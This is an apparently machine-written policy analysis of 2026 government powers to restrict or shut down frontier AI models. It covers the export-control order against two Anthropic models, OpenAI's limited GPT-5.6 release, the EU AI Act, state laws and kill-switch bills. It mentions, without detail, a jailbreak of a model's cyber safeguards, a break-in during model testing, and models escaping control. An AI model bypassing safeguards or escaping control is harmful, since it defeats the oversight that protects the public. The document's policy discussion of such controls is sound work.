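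One passage commits the signatories to comply with safety standards set or recognised by national authorities, with "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". Developers make a weaker specific promise to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The same sentence limits this support again, to what is appropriate and consistent with existing practices. The promise doesn't guarantee evaluators any minimum access or the right to publish.

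Developers made a firmer promise to install mechanisms that can shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, who could be very important when a company controls what its evaluators see. The text sets no deadlines and no common limit on risk. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the text lacks effective enforcement. A developer that already gives METR access could comply with little change, and one that refuses all outside evaluators could argue that testing was not "appropriate" for its model.

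## What powers governments have, and how far a restriction should go

Forcing a developer to withdraw a model requires legal authority, even if a tester has found the model dangerous. In June 2026 no American law gave officials that authority over AI models specifically. The Commerce Department instead used export controls, which Congress had written mainly for goods and technical know-how.

### The law behind the June order

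The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department decide which goods and technologies need an export licence. A company normally checks its product against a public list, but officials can also write to one company and tell it that it now needs a licence. This "is informed" letter, as lawyers call it, takes effect at once, without the public notice and comments that usually precede a new rule. Rozenshtein notes that the department had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. A client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the June order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

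Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, and a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The military-intelligence rule fits Lutnick's fear of foreign spies, but the order also covered Canadian nurses and Japanese banks. Commerce did not explain in the letter what military-intelligence use the models made possible.

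Anthropic could not have complied just by checking passports, because the export rules treat lawful permanent residents like citizens. A French engineer with permanent residence could have kept using Fable 5, while her French colleague on a temporary visa could not. Anthropic also often could not tell who was using the model. Greenberg Traurig points out that companies reach models through APIs built into internal tools, autonomous agents and other systems that pass on data automatically.

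Suppose an American company has 500 employees, ten of them on temporary visas, and its help desk sends everyone's questions to Fable 5 through one account. The order applies to those ten people, but Anthropic sees a single American customer, so it can be sure of obeying the order only by cutting off all 500.

### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

The Harvard Law Review essay gives reasons to doubt that Anthropic exported anything when a foreigner typed a question into Fable 5. Under the rules, an export inside the United States requires a "release" of technology to a foreigner. The department explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. It has also treated cloud computing as a service that the rules don't cover. A Fable user sees only the model's answers, not its weights, design or source code.

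Commerce could reply that users can distil the model by training another model on its outputs, so access may eventually give the technology away. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese developers do this. The essay answers by comparing distillation to reconstructing software's source code, which people write, from its object code, which computers run. An engineer can do this with a lot of work, yet the rules do not treat giving a foreigner object code in the United States as an export of the source code. If the possibility of reconstruction doesn't make that an export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model one. This is a good argument about what the current rules mean, but it barely addresses how dangerous distillation is, which whoever writes the next rule would need to judge.

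Rozenshtein, writing the day before the letter became public, found the legal basis at least plausible. The rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which can include software for cyberattacks. If Fable 5 explains to a foreigner how to build an intrusion tool, the explanation may be controlled technology, and the user has clearly received it. But most answers have nothing to do with cyberattacks. To ban all answers, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate out the dangerous ones. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that the letter named the two models rather than a particular kind of answer, and that answers nobody has asked for yet are only potential.

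The two readings have much in common. Rozenshtein also doubts that remote use of a model is an export. He points out that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of American technology, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it. Under both readings, the weights themselves probably count as technology, so the order's legal basis was strongest for Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights. Rozenshtein notes that these employees may include some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

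Sanctions law would have been no easier to use. It can cover some cloud services, as sanctions on Russia do, but Congress has barred the government from using it to restrict "informational materials", which may include a model and its answers. The company Legion Legaltech made that argument in a lawsuit against the order on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. The 2018 Act exempts export decisions from most of the usual rules for suing a federal agency, so challengers mainly have to argue that officials exceeded the Act or violated the Constitution.

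### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the order, officials restricted another company's model without sending a letter. CNN's *OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 rollout after Trump administration request* (2026) reports that the White House asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small number of government-approved partners. A source told CNN that OpenAI and the administration both considered the model "on par" with Mythos. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer". On 26 June OpenAI confirmed the limit in a post and objected that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and many others.

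The limit ended on 9 July, when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public. The News International's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 goes public Thursday after US standoff* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had cleared the model. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) describes it as the first American frontier model to pass through a government access process. According to Xinhua's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 AI model family* (2026), OpenAI said the GPT-5.6 models were better at biology and cybersecurity than earlier ones but did not reach its Critical threshold in either. The News International dates the restriction from mid-June, but OpenAI announced it 13 days before the public release. None of these reports explains what officials learned while the limit was in place.

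Washenko (2026), in *OpenAI will initially only release ChatGPT 5.6 to government-approved customers*, wrote, "So much for voluntary review." OpenAI could legally have refused to limit the launch, but it had just seen Commerce force a rival to switch off two models. Suppose a limited launch costs a company 1 unit and a forced withdrawal costs 4. The company does better to agree if it thinks refusal carries more than a 25% chance of a withdrawal order. Officials can therefore secure agreement without making a threat, even if their legal authority is doubtful, as long as the company expects to lose more while offline than it could recover in court.

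A request is also harder to challenge than an order. Lawyers could dispute the June order because Commerce had cited legal provisions in a letter. A customer shut out of GPT-5.6 could complain only about OpenAI's decision. It was also unclear which part of the government was in charge, since the request came from the White House and the clearance reportedly came from Commerce.

This doesn't prove that officials coerced OpenAI. According to CNN's source, the company saw the limited release as a path to a public one, and it may have preferred a slow launch to a shutdown afterwards.

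Officials also restricted OpenAI once they believed it had matched Mythos, which suggests that the models' abilities did matter to them and weakens the suspicion that safety was a pretext for punishing Anthropic. They were gentler with OpenAI, which negotiated its limit before the general public had the model, while Anthropic had only hours to respond. Timing explains part of that difference, because Anthropic's Fable 5 was already on sale and somebody had found a way round its safeguards. Bad relations with Anthropic may explain some of the rest.

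### What the laws in force allow

Apart from export controls, the main laws on frontier models are the EU's AI Act and three American state laws. Only the EU Act includes a power to take a model off the market.

| Law | Main duties | Power to stop a model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Get a licence before exporting controlled technology | Yes, if access counts as an export | In force, but Commerce has lifted the June order |
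| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | Yes, within the EU | Enforcement powers over general-purpose models date from 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | No | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | No | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
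| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar disclosures, plus a yearly independent audit | No | Takes effect at the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it. The European Commission can evaluate such a model itself. Under Article 93, it can then request that the developer reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that ignores the request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Like the White House's request to OpenAI, the Commission's request works like an order, but unlike the White House's, it has a published legal basis and penalty.

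Read literally, Article 93 requires less evidence for a recall than for milder measures to reduce a risk. The Commission can request the milder measures only if its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", but it can request a recall whenever that is "necessary and appropriate". The EU's general principle of proportionality should prevent the Commission from requesting a recall on weaker evidence. The Commission can also hold a structured dialogue with the developer first and make any promises the developer offers binding.

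The state laws rely on disclosure. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York's law covers large developers with annual revenue above $500 million and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor's bad report may embarrass a company into delaying a model, but the audit requirement doesn't let the auditor block its release.

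California's law can have more force than the table suggests, because the state can fine a large developer for breaking the framework that the developer published. If a company promises in its framework to halt development when a model reaches a certain level of ability, the state can enforce that promise. But the company writes the promise and can revise it, and the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for a frontier developer.

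None of the state laws would have helped much in June. The bypass exposed minor flaws, so it probably would not have counted as a critical incident, and officials heard about it from Amazon within days anyway.

### Proposals for a power to stop a model

The AI Kill Switch Act, the House bill that followed the break-in at Hugging Face, would create such a power in the United States. Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) explains that developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a system slowed or shut down after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence.

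Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill would cover systems whose training compute cost over $100 million and that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have to report covered incidents within 15 days. Fines could reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million for ignoring an emergency order. In late November the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee, but Lieu, who had just won the fourth-highest post among House Democrats, wanted Congress to pass it before the end of the session.

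Lieu cited both the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's two models as reasons for the bill, but as introduced it would probably have covered neither. It doesn't count anything that happens during structured testing as an incident, and it applies only to systems that a company offers to others. The Hugging Face break-in began in a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. Fable 5 was three days old when Commerce sent its letter, so it had no revenue from the previous year to bring it under the bill. In *AI #179 Part 2*, thezvi points out this gap for new models and thinks a model's first day is its most dangerous. The emergency power also concerns a "loss-of-control scenario", which *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) explains as a risky action the developer did not intend. That definition fits a model that escapes, but fits less well when a person tricks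 a model into helping with an attack.

Thezvi supports the bill but calls the fines highly affordable for a company whose alternative is to stop serving its model. They are affordable only for the biggest sellers. A company would have to earn $7.3 billion a year from a system to cover a fine of $20 million a day, and one that earned less would lose money by defying the order. A court injunction would matter more than the fine for the biggest sellers.

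The FRONTIER Act, another bipartisan House bill, would turn much of the California and New York approach into federal law and add an emergency shutdown power. Before reading the whole text, Thezvi thought it depended heavily on one Commerce Department official. If that official chose not to enforce the Act, the states could not step in, because the bill as introduced would bar them from imposing new substantive obligations on developers. In a November summary, Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, instead described the bill as keeping more protective state laws, but the sponsors had not published a revised text by the end of that month.

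Britain has a respected testing body, the UK AISI, but no law for it to use. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in the country's AI safety framework, including the lack of any power to restrict or halt a model's deployment. The UK AISI is not a regulator, and companies cooperate with it voluntarily, so they may not act when its assessment differs from theirs. The committee also wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks are acceptable, a decision developers now largely make themselves.

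A British power would have limited reach, because most of the leading developers are in the United States and China. Parliament could keep a model off the British market but could not stop a training run in California. Prime Minister Andy Burnham responded to some of the committee's concerns on 30 November (transcribed in Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He proposed four principles: human control at every level, transparency, independent verification, and AI for good. The first includes being able to intervene when AI goes wrong, but he presented all four as the start of an international conversation, and none is a legal power.

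### Was the June order proportionate?

A government with the power to stop a model still has to decide how far to go. Courts in Europe and Canada often judge restrictions by whether they are proportionate. American courts don't generally apply that test to export controls, so an order could fail it and still be lawful. Adapted to AI models, the test has five conditions:

1. The restriction has a legitimate aim.
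2. It helps to achieve that aim.
3. No milder measure would work about as well.
4. Its costs are in proportion to the harm it prevents.
5. It has a time limit, and somebody independent can review it.

The purpose of the June order was to keep a powerful hacking tool away from foreign military intelligence. That would be a legitimate aim for any government, even though some officials may also have wanted to hurt Anthropic.

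Whether the order served that aim depends on what the spies could have gained from the models. If Anthropic's comparison tests are right, they lost nothing when they lost Amazon's technique, because older models could do the same work. If they had access to Mythos 5, losing all of it would have been a bigger loss. As written, the order also let a spy agency keep using the models through an American front company. Anthropic closed that route only because it had to switch the models off for everyone.

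The order does worst on the third condition. Officials had at least three milder measures to consider:

- A filter against Amazon's technique would have left both models online. Commerce accepted one on 30 June. It did not exist on 12 June, however, and Anthropic needed time to train and test it.
- Vetted access was already in place for Mythos 5, which had gone only to Glasswing members. If officials distrusted a particular member, they could have demanded its removal. The jailbreak was no reason to withdraw Mythos 5 from the others, because that model had no cyber safeguards to get past.
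- A short pause of Fable 5 alone, for perhaps a week, would have given CAISI time to repeat Anthropic's comparison.

Officials say they first asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw Fable 5, and that it refused. If so, they had good reason to impose a pause. But a refusal doesn't explain why the licence requirement needed to be open-ended or to cover Mythos 5. On 26 June the government restored access to Mythos 5 for selected American organisations, the same day OpenAI confirmed a similar arrangement for GPT-5.6. Nobody has explained why vetted access would have been unsafe two weeks earlier.

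The disruption caused by the order is harder to judge, since officials published no estimate of it or of the harm they expected the order to prevent. Losing two new models for eighteen days is a small disruption if it prevented a break-in at a power company. But much of the disruption added no protection. The order cut off hospitals in allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign researchers, although the rule that Commerce cited is about military-intelligence users in a few countries.

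On the last condition, Sacks said the government would lift the control once Anthropic patched the jailbreak, but officials were not obliged to do so, and they offered no independent review. The AI Act's structured dialogue, or a hearing before a judge within a few days, would have let Anthropic present its comparison tests to someone other than the officials who sent the letter.

OpenAI's limited release does better on the third and fourth conditions, because few people lost a tool they already relied on. It does no better on the fifth. Approving customers one by one also lets officials influence which companies gain an advantage. Officials could have reduced that risk by publishing criteria, for example that a customer runs critical infrastructure, has identified the staff who will use the model and keeps records of their use.

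If serious harm could come within days, officials may have to start with a pause, then move to vetted access and filters as they learn more. Otherwise, they can usually start with filters and vetted access and use a pause only if needed. CNN quotes Brad Carson, who heads the AI safety group Public First, as saying that a government may recall dangerous AI models as it does other products, provided it acts transparently and fairly.

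### Models inside companies

Taking a model off the market leaves its developer free to keep using it. The Hugging Face break-in involved a model that no customer could buy. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky non-public uses of advanced models as well as public releases.

Current law hardly restricts how a company uses its own model internally. The EU Act largely exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Kill Switch Act would apply only to systems offered to others. The California and New York laws include reporting on the risks of internal use, but reporting doesn't stop that use. Only the June order restricted use inside a company, and it did so by nationality. A Canadian employee could not have used Mythos 5 even to test the repair, while an American colleague could have used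 it for any task.

A better rule would depend on what the model can do and how well the developer contains it. An authority could order a company to stop a training run, or to disconnect a model from the internet, until someone has checked the containment. This is technically possible, since OpenAI can already halt a training job's output within 35 seconds. Such an order would also be easier to justify than a withdrawal, because no hospital or bank would lose a service. It would be harder to enforce, though. Millions of people could check that Anthropic had switched off Fable 5, but outsiders would have to rely on embedded evaluators, computer records or whistleblowers to check that a company had stopped using a model internally. The Commons committee lists internal controls and whistleblower protection among the ten gaps it identified.

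### Models with released weights

None of these powers reaches weights that people have already downloaded. thezvi notes that the House bill effectively exempts open-weight models. A recall under the EU Act could make a developer or website delete its own copies, but not copies held by anyone else. Export rules have the same limit because they exclude software that has already been widely distributed.

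A power to stop such a model is therefore useful only before release. Supporters of open weights worry that lawmakers will write a rule for hosted models and later extend it to downloadable ones, whose developers could not comply. Thezvi replies that the government already has other tools for banning open models if it wants to, and also argues that a law cannot deal with catastrophic risks if it lets anyone publish any model under any circumstances. That second argument is right for models that could cause a catastrophe, but it does not justify restricting the many small models that could not, so the rule would need a capability threshold.

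The proportionality test also has a different result for weights. The mildest effective measure may be a delay before release, because neither a filter nor a pause after publication would work. During the delay, the developer would offer the model through its own servers while outsiders test a version without safeguards. If they find nothing serious, the developer can publish the weights after losing some weeks. The authority should still have to give reasons and a deadline, or the delay could become a ban.

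The rule would bind only developers within the government's jurisdiction. The Commons committee points out that Chinese companies are releasing more and more open-weight models, and that these are cheap, easy to adopt and difficult to control. If an American company must withhold its weights while a Chinese company publishes an equally capable model, the delay prevents little harm. A delay would still be worthwhile for a model much more capable than any people can already download.
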